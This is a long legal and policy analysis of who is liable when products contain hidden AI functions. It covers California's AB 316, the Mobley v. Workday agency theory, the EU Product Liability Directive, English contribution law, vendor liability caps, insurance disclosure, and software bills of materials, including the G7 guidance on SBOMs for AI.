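TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that judges would read it as excluding any evidence about the AI, even evidence on what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable or whether someone else was partly to blame. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316*, amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows evidence on all three subjects. Claimants must still prove every element of their case.

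Baker Botts call AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted", and it is very narrow for hidden AI functions. It probably covers a deployer that did not know it was using AI, because the word "used" has no knowledge condition. But such a deployer would seldom want to blame an autonomous machine. It would rather argue, as AB 316 permits, that it could not have foreseen harm from a function nobody had mentioned and that the vendor was at fault for not mentioning it.

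The strength of the foreseeability argument will depend on ordinary negligence law. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) looks at Colossus, a program that many insurers adopted around the late 1990s to value injury claims. Insurers described it as advisory, but courts and regulators examined whether claims staff could depart from its figures in practice. The article concludes that when an organisation selects a system, sets its parameters and builds it into daily work, the output is part of the organisation's own conduct. A deployer whose product contains a hidden AI function has built the output into its work, but it did not select the function or set its parameters.

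According to the article, another party's act breaks the chain of causation in Colorado only if it was unforeseeable and fully independent. A vendor's secret addition of a scoring function might meet that test, but an addition announced in an email the deployer never opens probably would not. If California's courts take a similar view, a deployer's best evidence will be a record of what it asked its vendor and what the vendor replied.

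## Liability of vendors and component makers, and the deployer's recourse against them

A person harmed by a hidden AI function may prefer to sue the firm that built it. The vendor may have more money than the deployer and is better placed to explain what its software did. But the injured person usually has no contract with the vendor, so the claim needs another legal basis. Job applicants in the United States are relying on the word "agent" in the discrimination statutes. In the EU, new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

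### Suing the vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026).

Federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination bind employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco accepted that Workday could be such an agent. If the allegations were true, Workday's customers had delegated to it a job their own staff used to do, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. One applicant, Mobley, received a rejection at 1.55 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday compared itself to a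 firm that teaches people to use a spreadsheet, but the judge replied that a spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also found nothing in the statutes that treats a decision by software differently from one by a person.

Before the hearing in *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge asked both sides about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and an employer that uses the tool without knowing this. On Workday's reading of the law, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employer did not intend to discriminate and the vendor was not covered. Golden, in *Can AI Discriminate?*, thinks this question shaped the whole ruling. The judge still dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged that Workday meant to exclude anyone, but she allowed his disparate-impact claims, which do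 not require intent, to go ahead.

In May 2025 the judge preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action on the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that Mobley could notify other applicants and invite them to join, and that Workday could present its own evidence after the parties exchanged documents. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so this may be the largest such collective ever, according to Chang.

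On 22 June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law as well. She rejected Workday's argument that an agent's liability should depend on its customers' liability, following a California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that applicants in other states may also be able to use the California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California.

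No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anybody. Workday also argues that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over unintended effects, and in March 2026 it asked for permission to appeal early on that point. Chang expects that within the next few years the case will reach summary judgment, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

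### Functions the employer never delegated

Agency law fits software awkwardly because an agent normally acts subject to its principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate. Chang argues that the employer keeps the right of control even if it never uses it, because it can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract.

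This answer is less convincing for a hidden function, because a deployer cannot switch off a feature it does not know about. Consent is a bigger difficulty, because an agency relationship begins when the principal agrees to have someone act on its behalf. In Judge Lin's hypothetical, the employer had agreed to let the vendor screen applicants but did not know about one criterion. The haulage company in Denver had not agreed to let its vendor screen anyone, and its recruiters thought they were reading a list in order of arrival.

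California's employment regulations might help an applicant in that position. As Chang quotes them, they define an agent as anyone acting on an employer's behalf, "directly or indirectly", to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercised. The vendor was exercising such a function, but it is odd to say it acted on the employer's behalf when it hid what it was doing from the employer.

It is also unclear how far up the supply chain the theory goes. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools integrate assessments called pymetrics, which use neuroscience data and AI. An independent firm that supplies such a component contracts with the vendor, and no employer delegates anything to it directly. In July 2025 Judge Lin extended the collective to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before, although Workday argued that they ran on a separate technology platform. She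 focused on what the features did in the hiring process. That reasoning could also apply to an independent component supplier, but she did not have to decide that question because Workday owned HiredScore.

Chang excludes firms that only publish a model's weights for others to run, since no employer has delegated a decision to them. For software that only makes recommendations, Chang would ask whether recruiters really consider them. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never reject its recommendations, but not if its score is one of several inputs. Until they saw the employer's records, applicants would struggle to prove which kind of vendor was involved.

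Chang finds support for the theory in the similar terms that the judge, California's regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers now use to describe agency, and calls the three independent. They were hardly independent, since the regulations and the latest complaint both came after the 2024 ruling. The plaintiffs' lawyers very likely borrowed language that had already worked.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

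The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even without proof that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). It replaces a 1985 directive that left lawyers unsure whether software was a product.

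Under the European Union's directive, software now counts as a product however the customer gets it, including when it runs on the vendor's computers and the customer pays a subscription. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, providers of AI systems should count as manufacturers.

If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's maker, provided the product's maker built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. The injured person can claim the full amount from either. A digital service that the product needs in order to work can also be a component, and this probably includes a rented model that a vendor's software calls over the internet.

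Suppose a hospital in Vilnius buys a records system in 2027 with the hidden triage model described earlier, which nobody tested on referral letters about children. A sick child waits four extra months and her condition worsens. Her parents could sue the vendor, the component supplier that built the model, or both. They would have to prove that the system was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that this harmed her. Not knowing the model was there would not be a defence for the vendor. The law does allow a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available to anyone at the time could not have revealed the defect, but a simple trial with children's letters would have revealed this one.

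The directive does not impose liability on a hospital or other deployer that merely uses a product. A deployer can become liable if it puts its own name on the product and presents itself as the maker, as a hospital might with a rebranded symptom checker. It can also become liable if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from software still within its control, including updates. Under the recitals, an update that substantially modifies a product also counts as a new release on the date of the update. A vendor that sold a plain records system in 2024 and adds automatic triage in 2027 has therefore probably brought the modified system under the new rules.

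### Getting the evidence and finding the maker

The claimant needs documents that only the manufacturer has. If a claim is plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and it can take steps to protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents from information it already holds. If it fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

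The court makes the same presumption if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The example in the recitals is a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires.

Another presumption is meant for complicated products. If a defect or its causal link to the harm would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. In a case about AI, claimants do not have to explain how the system works or why it makes their task difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

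The claimant gets this help only after finding someone to sue. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a vendor that knows nothing about a component may have little to hand over. The directive does not regulate disclosure by people or firms outside the case. But if nobody can identify a liable firm in the EU, the injured person can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself, so firms that resell software have a reason to record where they got it.

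The time limits also partly allow for hidden suppliers. The injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and the identity of a liable firm. But the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, even if nobody has discovered the component. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years.

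### What the directive leaves out

The directive provides compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Only individuals can claim for their own losses, so a deployer cannot use the directive to recover the cost of replacing faulty software.

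The directive does not cover financial loss on its own, privacy infringements or discrimination, which rules out most of the cases discussed so far. A rejected job applicant, a student whose face a snack machine measured and a shopper in front of a mall directory would have to rely on another law. The directive is useful mainly where a hidden function injures someone, as in hospitals, cars and machinery.

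It also leaves out free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into its product is liable for the defects, but the original developer is not. A university that openly releases a model's weights for research is probably exempt, but a company that does so to attract customers for its paid services may not be. The text does not settle how much commercial purpose would remove the exemption.

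### National laws that are not ready

Each EU member state has to write a directive's requirements into its national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, as of late summer, only three of the 27 had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Another twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were expecting to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the total may have risen since.

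Until a country passes a statute implementing the directive, an injured patient there cannot simply rely on the directive against a software vendor, because under general EU law a directive does not by itself impose duties on private firms. National courts must interpret existing law to match the directive where they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for implementing the directive late, but neither is as good for the patient as a statute.

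The countries that do legislate will also differ somewhat. Finland plans to keep holding manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden have also proposed gentler wording for the presumption that applies when proof is difficult. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this wording, since it mostly forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

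### Sound components in defective products

American product liability law has a rule for component makers, which the American Law Institute set out in its 1998 Restatement. The seller of a component is liable if the component was defective. If the component was sound, the seller is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective. Without this limit, a firm that sells valves would have to study the design of every machine that contains one.

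The directive resembles the American rule in that it makes a component maker liable only if the component is defective. The two differ more in what each side must prove. Under the directive, a component maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. In an American case, the injured person must prove the defect in the component, or the component maker's participation, without the directive's presumptions. American courts also still disagree about when software is a product.

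It is hard to say what a sound foundation model is. A model that is sometimes wrong about drug doses may be perfectly good for writing letters. If a vendor builds it into a dosing tool and a patient is injured, the developer will say that the vendor chose the wrong part. The patient will say that a model that invents doses without any sign of doubt is defective whatever it is for, and the rule does not resolve that disagreement.

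Participation may be easier to prove. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a boy who had killed himself sued Google and the company behind his chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had helped integrate its models into the chatbot. The parties later agreed to settle, so the allegation never came to trial. A developer that only sells access to its model under standard terms, as most do with small customers, participates far less than Google allegedly did.

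### How far up the chain English negligence law goes

England is outside the directive, and its strict liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is to review how the law treats pure software. But Northern Ireland must implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* points out. For now, a patient may be able to claim for defective diagnostic software without proving negligence in Belfast but not in Liverpool.

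The patient in Liverpool has to show that the firm owed them a duty of care. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks this is harder to show against firms further up the supply chain. The developer of a narrow tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. A duty is more likely if the developer has already sent out updates to deal with risks. But A&O Shearman argue that a developer that withholds a needed update to avoid owing a duty is more likely to cause harm, and to be in breach if a court finds a duty anyway.

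A foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that somebody else failed to test properly. A general-purpose model has so many uses that it may be difficult to show that any particular one was foreseeable. Hidden functions make this harder, since the developer may be as unaware as the deployer that its model is sorting a hospital's waiting list. But foreseeability depends on what the developer did. A developer that advertises its model to hospitals, or helps a vendor adapt it to read referral letters, could not easily claim that its use in patient care was unforeseeable.

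The Taskforce leaves open two other ways to hold the developer liable. Someone who creates a source of danger can be liable for what others do with it, but the Taskforce expects this to be rare for AI and rarer still for general-purpose systems. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. That could become important as vendors build more products on agents that carry out whole tasks by themselves.

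The application developer is more exposed to liability because it chose the purpose and can foresee who might get hurt. If it promises a hospital full compensation but can recover only a year's subscription fees from its model supplier, it has to pay the difference itself.

### Contribution between wrongdoers

A deployer that has compensated the injured person may seek a contribution under England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court then decides what share is just and equitable, given each party's responsibility. A deployer that was blameless and liable only because of a non-delegable duty can ask for the whole amount.

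Under the Act, the deployer can recover contribution only from parties that are themselves liable to the injured person. If a foundation model developer owed the patient no duty, it owes the hospital no contribution, however bad its model was. This restriction matters less against the vendor, because the deployer can sue it for breach of their contract.

The time to claim contribution is also short. In England, a deployer normally has two years from the judgment or settlement. If the careless firm was a third-tier supplier, the deployer has to find out within that time that the firm exists and what it did wrong.

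American employers have less recourse. The US Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that an employer that has paid for discrimination under Title VII has no right to contribution from others who took part. An employer whose recruitment software discriminated therefore has no general right under Title VII to make the vendor pay a share. It has to rely on its contract with the vendor, unless a state statute such as Colorado's new Act divides the responsibility.

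The EU directive leaves recourse to national law, and mentions it only for the businesses that the directive makes liable. A hospital that has paid its patient is usually not one of them. It might still be able to claim under the directive, which allows claims by someone who has taken over the injured person's rights under national law or a contract, as insurers often do. Firms cannot use a contract to limit their liability to the injured person. National courts will have to decide whether a vendor could still enforce a limit in its contract with the hospital.

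A manufacturer that builds a software component into its product can agree with the component's supplier not to seek recourse against it for defects, provided the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it released the component. The injured person can still sue the supplier.

### Warranties, caps and indemnities

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true, for instance that a product complies with the law. If the promise proves untrue, the deployer can claim for breach without showing that the vendor was careless. A warranty that the vendor has disclosed every AI function in the product would work well for hidden functions, because the vendor would be in breach if it had left one out, even by mistake.

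The vendor's standard terms are unlikely to contain such a promise. Loring and Sevener (2025), in *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze*, cite a study in which only 17% of AI vendors warranted that they complied with regulations, while 88% capped their liability. A cap limits what a vendor will pay, however large the loss it caused, and was often set at the monthly subscription fee.

These are the best figures available, but the evidence for them is weak. Loring and Sevener attribute them to market analysis by legal technology platforms, but do not name the study, give the number of contracts or explain how the contracts were selected. If they were standard forms from vendors' websites, the study would miss what large customers negotiate. The figure for caps is still believable, because software companies limited their liability long before they sold AI. It would be more useful to know how high the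 caps are and which losses they exempt.

A contract may require either the vendor or the deployer to indemnify the other. Loring and Sevener report that vendors' contracts routinely require the customer to cover the vendor against discrimination claims, though a deployer might expect the reverse. If Mobley wins, Workday may be able to recover part of what it owes from the employers he chose not to sue, depending on their contracts. An indemnity for any claim arising from the customer's "use of the service" could cover claims about a function the customer had never heard of.

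Workday has more than ten thousand corporate customers, and Chang argues that the law should hold the firm that makes the decision accountable and let the parties negotiate who bears the cost. This reasonably describes a bargain between Workday and a multinational bank, but not the position of a small clinic that clicked to accept the terms. Nor can the parties sensibly price a risk if one of them does not know it exists.

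Courts do not always enforce these clauses. English judges can refuse to enforce a cap in a business's standard terms if it is unreasonable, though they are reluctant to release large companies from terms they agreed to. They also do not let a party limit its liability for its own fraud. A vendor that told a hospital its product contained no AI, knowing that it did, could lose the protection of its cap. A vendor that said nothing would be safer, because English law does not generally treat a failure to volunteer information as fraud. New York courts will not enforce a cap that leaves only nominal damages if the party relying on it was grossly negligent.

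### What a cap does to the deployer's share

Suppose an English hospital pays a patient £1,000,000 after a diagnostic tool fails. A court finds the vendor 70% responsible, the developer of the underlying model 10%, and the hospital 20% because it ignored a warning in the release notes. Assume that all three were liable to the patient and can afford to pay.

Without a cap, the hospital recovers £700,000 from the vendor and £100,000 from the model developer. It bears £200,000, which matches its share of the blame. If its contract validly caps the vendor's liability at £100,000, and the cap covers claims for contribution, the hospital recovers £100,000 from each and bears £800,000.

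| Situation | Recovered from vendor | Recovered from model developer | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | £700,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Vendor's liability capped at £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £800,000 |
| Same cap, and the model developer owed the patient no duty | £100,000 | Nothing | £900,000 |

The last row is the more realistic one if the Taskforce is right about foundation models. The cap costs the hospital an extra £600,000, three times what it bears in the first row for its own mistake. Whether the hospital bears that extra cost depends on whom the patient sues. The vendor's cap is in a contract with the hospital, so it does not bind the patient. If the patient sues the vendor for the whole £1,000,000, the vendor can recover £200,000 from the hospital and £100,000 from the developer, so the hospital bears only its fair share. A vendor can prevent this by having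 the hospital indemnify it against patients' claims. The hospital would then reimburse the vendor in full and could hope to recover only the developer's £100,000.

Patients may choose whom to sue based on which firm they have heard of. A patient harmed by a hidden function will usually have heard only of the hospital, and the cap costs the hospital most when the patient sues it.

### Insurance for a function nobody knew about

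Insurance could pay for losses above a liability cap, if the policy covers the claim. Loring and Sevener warn that discrimination by an algorithm does not fit easily into cyber, professional or general liability policies. Their list omits employment practices insurance, which many American employers buy and which usually covers discrimination claims by job applicants. A landlord or lender would need a different policy.

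Some insurers now expressly exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions would clearly apply to a chatbot, but they might not apply to a program that only scores people, since it does not generate text or images in the ordinary sense. A broader exclusion for any use of AI would leave the deployer uninsured even for AI functions it did not know it was using.

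Insurers also ask applicants whether they use AI, and a deployer unaware of a hidden AI function may innocently answer no. In England a business buying insurance must disclose the important facts that it knows or that a reasonable search would have revealed. If it failed to search properly but was not reckless, the insurer can reduce the payment in proportion to the extra premium it would have charged. If the insurer would not have offered the policy, it can refuse the claim and return the premium. An organisation that has never listed the software it runs would struggle to show that it had searched.

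## Software bills of materials and their extension to AI

An organisation that wants to know which AI it is running has to find out what is inside the products it buys. Software companies already produce software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a program's components so that security staff can find the faulty ones. How useful an SBOM is for finding hidden AI functions depends on what the vendor includes in it and who can see it.

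### How an SBOM works

Most companies build their programs partly from libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that somebody else maintains, and those libraries often rely on other libraries. The components that a program uses directly are its top-level dependencies, and the components that those rely on, at any depth, are its transitive dependencies. An SBOM records both kinds as a tree with the finished product at the root.

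In December 2021 security researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a computer by getting a program to log a specially written line of text. A fix came quickly, but many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j, because it was often inside a component of another component. A hospital with a software bill of materials (SBOM) for every product could have searched those lists for Log4j in minutes.

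The search depends on identifiers because people write the same component's name in different ways. A Package-URL combines the place that distributes a component with its name and version, so one vulnerable release of Log4j is `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`. The US government's vulnerability database uses another scheme, Common Platform Enumeration. Security software compares the identifiers in an SBOM with a database of known faults and reports any matches. Some matches are harmless because the product never runs the faulty code, and the vendor can explain this in a machine-readable Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) notice.

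This process finds only published faults. A face detector that works perfectly has no entry in a vulnerability database, so the software does not flag it. A deployer looking for hidden AI has to read the list of components or search it for suspicious ones.

Vendors normally generate SBOMs with software tools. A tool can read the source code before the build (the step that turns source code into a working program), record what goes into the program during the build, or examine the finished program and infer what it contains. A deployer or regulator without access to the source code can use only the last method, which involves more guesswork.

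The two main formats are SPDX, which began as a way to track software licences, and CycloneDX, which came from OWASP, a non-profit software security group. Both can record the basic facts about components, and tools can convert between them.

### The 2026 Minimum Elements

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* on 29 July 2026. It replaces a US list from 2021 and raises the number of data fields from seven to 17.

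| | On the 2021 list | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About the SBOM | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, format name, format version, stage of generation, tool name, tool version, SBOM version |
| About each component | Name, version, producer (formerly "supplier"), identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes, so a deployer can check that the component on its machine is the one on the list.

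The 2021 list called for only top-level dependencies because the tools of the time could not reliably go further. The new version calls for every component, including transitive dependencies, with "no minimum depth", which seems to mean that vendors should no longer stop at a particular layer.

The change from "supplier" to "producer" helps when several companies stand between the maker and the buyer. Under the old wording, an SBOM author might name the distributor. The new field is for the firm that created the component. In the Waterloo case, even Ontario's privacy regulator at first misidentified that firm.

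Authors must also distinguish information they lack from information they are withholding. A deployer that sees "withheld" beside a component knows the vendor has the information and can press for it.

Under CISA's guidance, an SBOM "may exclude non-code files", which makes AI harder to find. A trained model is usually a large file of numbers, called weights, that a separate program loads and runs. CISA says elsewhere in the document that AI systems can be components, so a careful author would list the model. But an author who treated the weights as data could leave them out and still claim to have followed the guidance.

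CISA also acknowledges that SBOMs fit rented online software poorly. The operator may change such software many times a day, and a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both the operator and its customers. The document creates no legal requirements, so other rules determine whether anyone has to produce an SBOM.

### Who must hold an SBOM and who may see it

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest law on the subject. It covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU, but not most medical devices, which have their own rules. The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), but its duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties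 Start September 11 2026* (2026) notes that this reporting duty covers products already on the market. Manufacturers must draw up an SBOM from 11 December 2027, but this applies to older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date.

The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the list to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". This is roughly the depth that CISA has just dropped. The European Commission can specify the format and contents of SBOMs in more detail, and could use that power to ask for more layers of dependencies or for information about AI.

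A manufacturer does not have to publish its SBOM or give it to customers. If it decides to let customers see the SBOM, it must tell them where to find it. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, can demand a copy if it needs one to verify that the product meets the cybersecurity rules. These authorities can also collect SBOMs to study which software the EU depends on, but they may share the results only as anonymised totals.

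Component suppliers have a stronger duty to the firms they supply. If a product is meant to be built into other products, its maker must give the integrator the information needed to complete the integrator's own technical documentation. Under these rules, the firm that wrote the face-detection software at Waterloo would have had to give that information to the maker of the snack machine, but neither firm would have had to give the university a list of components.

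Customers have a right to a description of the product's intended purpose and "essential functionalities". This description may be more useful to a deployer than a list of libraries. But a manufacturer could argue that a snack machine's essential function is selling snacks, and not mention that the machine also estimates ages.

The Act also probably does not treat a foundation model that a vendor rents on standard terms as part of the vendor's product. It counts remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed under its own responsibility, and the product needs the processing to perform one of its functions.

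In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A company seeking permission to sell such a device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The statute does not specify how many levels of subcomponents the SBOM must cover, or require the company to give hospitals a copy. Nonbinding FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers make SBOMs available to users.

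A system for storing patient records is not normally a medical device, so the American rule usually would not apply to it. Adding a model that identifies urgent patients might make the system a medical device, and the vendor would then have to give the FDA an SBOM. But a vendor that mentions the model only in a manual for engineers may not have considered whether it needs the FDA's permission.

US federal software purchasing rules have become looser. From 2022, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices, and allowed agencies to request SBOMs. In January 2026 it withdrew that policy and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Agencies can still contract for the right to a current SBOM on request, but no government-wide rule requires them to.

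| Rule | Who must have an SBOM | Who can demand it | Does the deployer have a right to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | The manufacturer | Market surveillance authorities | No |
| US medical device law | The company applying to sell the device | The FDA | No, though the FDA recommends sharing it |
| US federal purchasing since January 2026 | A producer whose contract requires it | The purchasing agency | Only under the contract |

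Private buyers can also demand SBOMs in their contracts. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed organisations in late 2025 and received 334 responses. Only 10% of respondents had made SBOMs mandatory in their supplier contracts, according to *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (ENISA, 2026). Another 37% included the requirement in some contracts, and 27% were planning to.

### What the G7 document adds

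CISA's document applies to AI software but has no special fields for it. For those it refers readers to guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries and the European Commission. The guidance came out on 12 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. It describes an "SBOM for AI", which supplements the ordinary SBOM and has seven clusters of information:

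- **Metadata** covers the SBOM itself, such as its author, date and version.
- **System-level properties** include the system's components, inputs and outputs, data flows and intended area of use.
- **Models** covers each model's producer, version, abilities, known limitations, training and origins.
- **Datasets** covers the data behind the models, including its source and sensitivity.
- **Infrastructure** covers the hardware and supporting software.
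- **Security properties** covers protective measures and known vulnerabilities.
- **Key performance indicators** include uptime and resistance to manipulation.

The entry for a model can name several producers, since one company may have trained the model and another adapted it. The entry should also identify any earlier model that this one was derived from. For datasets, the G7 group asks how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or otherwise sensitive material.

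The data flow field is the most useful for revealing hidden functions. It covers both information moving between parts of the system and connections to outside services. A vendor that filled it in properly would disclose a foundation model its product uses over the internet, even though no part of that model is in the product.

The group considered a field for how much a system decides by itself, but left it out because countries may handle the question differently, for instance through safety rules. Buyers who deploy a system would have to work this out from other fields, even though a hospital's liability, for example, may depend on whether software only highlights suspicious areas for a radiologist or clears scans without one.

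The group calls its elements "minimum" but states that they are not mandatory and create no standards or legislation. A vendor can ignore the document, or complete only the easy fields and still call the result an SBOM for AI.

### One snack machine in two lists

Consider a snack machine that estimates customers' ages, like those at Waterloo. The machine and its suppliers here are fictional, but OpenCV and ONNX Runtime are real. OpenCV is a popular library for processing images, and ONNX Runtime runs trained models. An ordinary SBOM might contain this entry for the face-analysis component:

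| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component name | ak-core |
| Producer | Brightlane Sensing |
| Version | 1.6.2 |
| Identifier | `pkg:generic/ak-core@1.6.2` |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 9f2c41… |
| Licence | Proprietary |
| Part of | SnackPoint control software 4.2 |
| Depends on | OpenCV 4.10.0, ONNX Runtime 1.18.0 |

A purchasing officer would learn almost nothing from this entry. A software engineer might notice that OpenCV and ONNX Runtime together suggest a trained model examining pictures, but the entry does not show what the machine uses them for. It could be using them to check that a chocolate bar has dropped. The entry also does not list the model's weights.

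The engineer would lose even that clue if the manufacturer listed only the top-level dependencies, which is all the Cyber Resilience Act requires. The list would then include ak-core but omit OpenCV and ONNX Runtime, which are one layer down in the machine's software.

Part of an SBOM for AI for the same machine might read:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| System components | Face detector, age and gender estimator, people counter |
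| Intended application area | Real-time audience measurement in shops |
| System data flow | Camera → face detector → age and gender estimator → sales record → Brightlane's cloud service |
| Model name and producer | AgeNet 2.0, Brightlane Sensing |
| Model input and output | Input: image of a face. Output: estimated age, "male" or "female" |
| Known limitations | Less accurate for customers under 18 |
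| Model lineage | Adapted from an earlier face model; name unknown |
| Dataset content and sensitivity | Labelled photographs of faces; personal data |
| Dataset provenance | Withheld |

Nobody needs technical training to see that this machine analyses faces. A privacy officer who read it would know to carry out a risk assessment, and would hardly need the missing details about the model's origins to decide that.

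At Waterloo, however, three companies would have had to forward the list before it reached the university. None had an obvious reason to read it, and the one closest to the university seems not to have known about the face detection.

The two kinds of SBOM also differ for the hospital whose staff don't know that its records system sorts referral letters by urgency. If the vendor sends each letter to another company's model over the internet, the product contains only the code that makes the connection. If the vendor used the model company's own library for this, that company's name will probably appear in an ordinary SBOM. If it used a general library for sending web requests, the hospital would see a component that thousands of harmless programs share. When the model company replaces its model, nothing in the vendor's product changes, so the vendor has no reason to issue a new SBOM. The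 G7 fields would reveal the connection, but somebody would have to keep the recorded model version up to date.

If recruitment software starts to rank applicants after an update, the ranking function could be missing from both the SBOM and the SBOM for AI. Suppose the vendor's own programmers wrote a scoring formula into the main program. CISA expects an SBOM to include a vendor's own components if they are separate, trackable units, and a few hundred lines in a larger program may not qualify. The vendor might also regard the formula as a sorting feature rather than AI, and so not prepare an SBOM for AI. If the ranking came from a bought-in component instead, a deployer that compared the SBOMs from before and after the update would at least see a new entry.

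### How complete and accurate the lists are

In ENISA's survey, 39% of buyers said they never received an SBOM from the manufacturer for the packaged software they bought, and another 39% said they rarely did. Only 2% said they always received one.

The SBOMs that respondents receive are often too shallow. While 24% of respondents needed an SBOM covering every layer of a product, only 14% received one. A further 27% needed full depth with any unknown parts marked, and 12% received it. Almost half the respondents (45%) said that no more than a quarter of their suppliers met their requirements. The most common complaint was incompleteness, followed by inaccurate identifiers, which make it harder to match components with known faults.

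ENISA's respondents probably get better lists than the average deployer. About two-thirds worked for organisations with more than 250 employees, and over 80% belonged to companies that the Cyber Resilience Act directly affects. A secondary school or a small clinic is unlikely to get lists as good. The survey results are also respondents' impressions, since ENISA did not check any SBOMs against the software they described.

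In 2024 Sheng Yu and colleagues ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools often produced different lists for the same project, and they missed dependencies. Open-source projects should be easier to check than finished commercial products, because their source code is public. The tools may have improved in the two years since, and CISA now writes that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate", but it offers no measurements. In ENISA's survey, 62% of respondents still found a high degree of completeness quite or extremely difficult to achieve.

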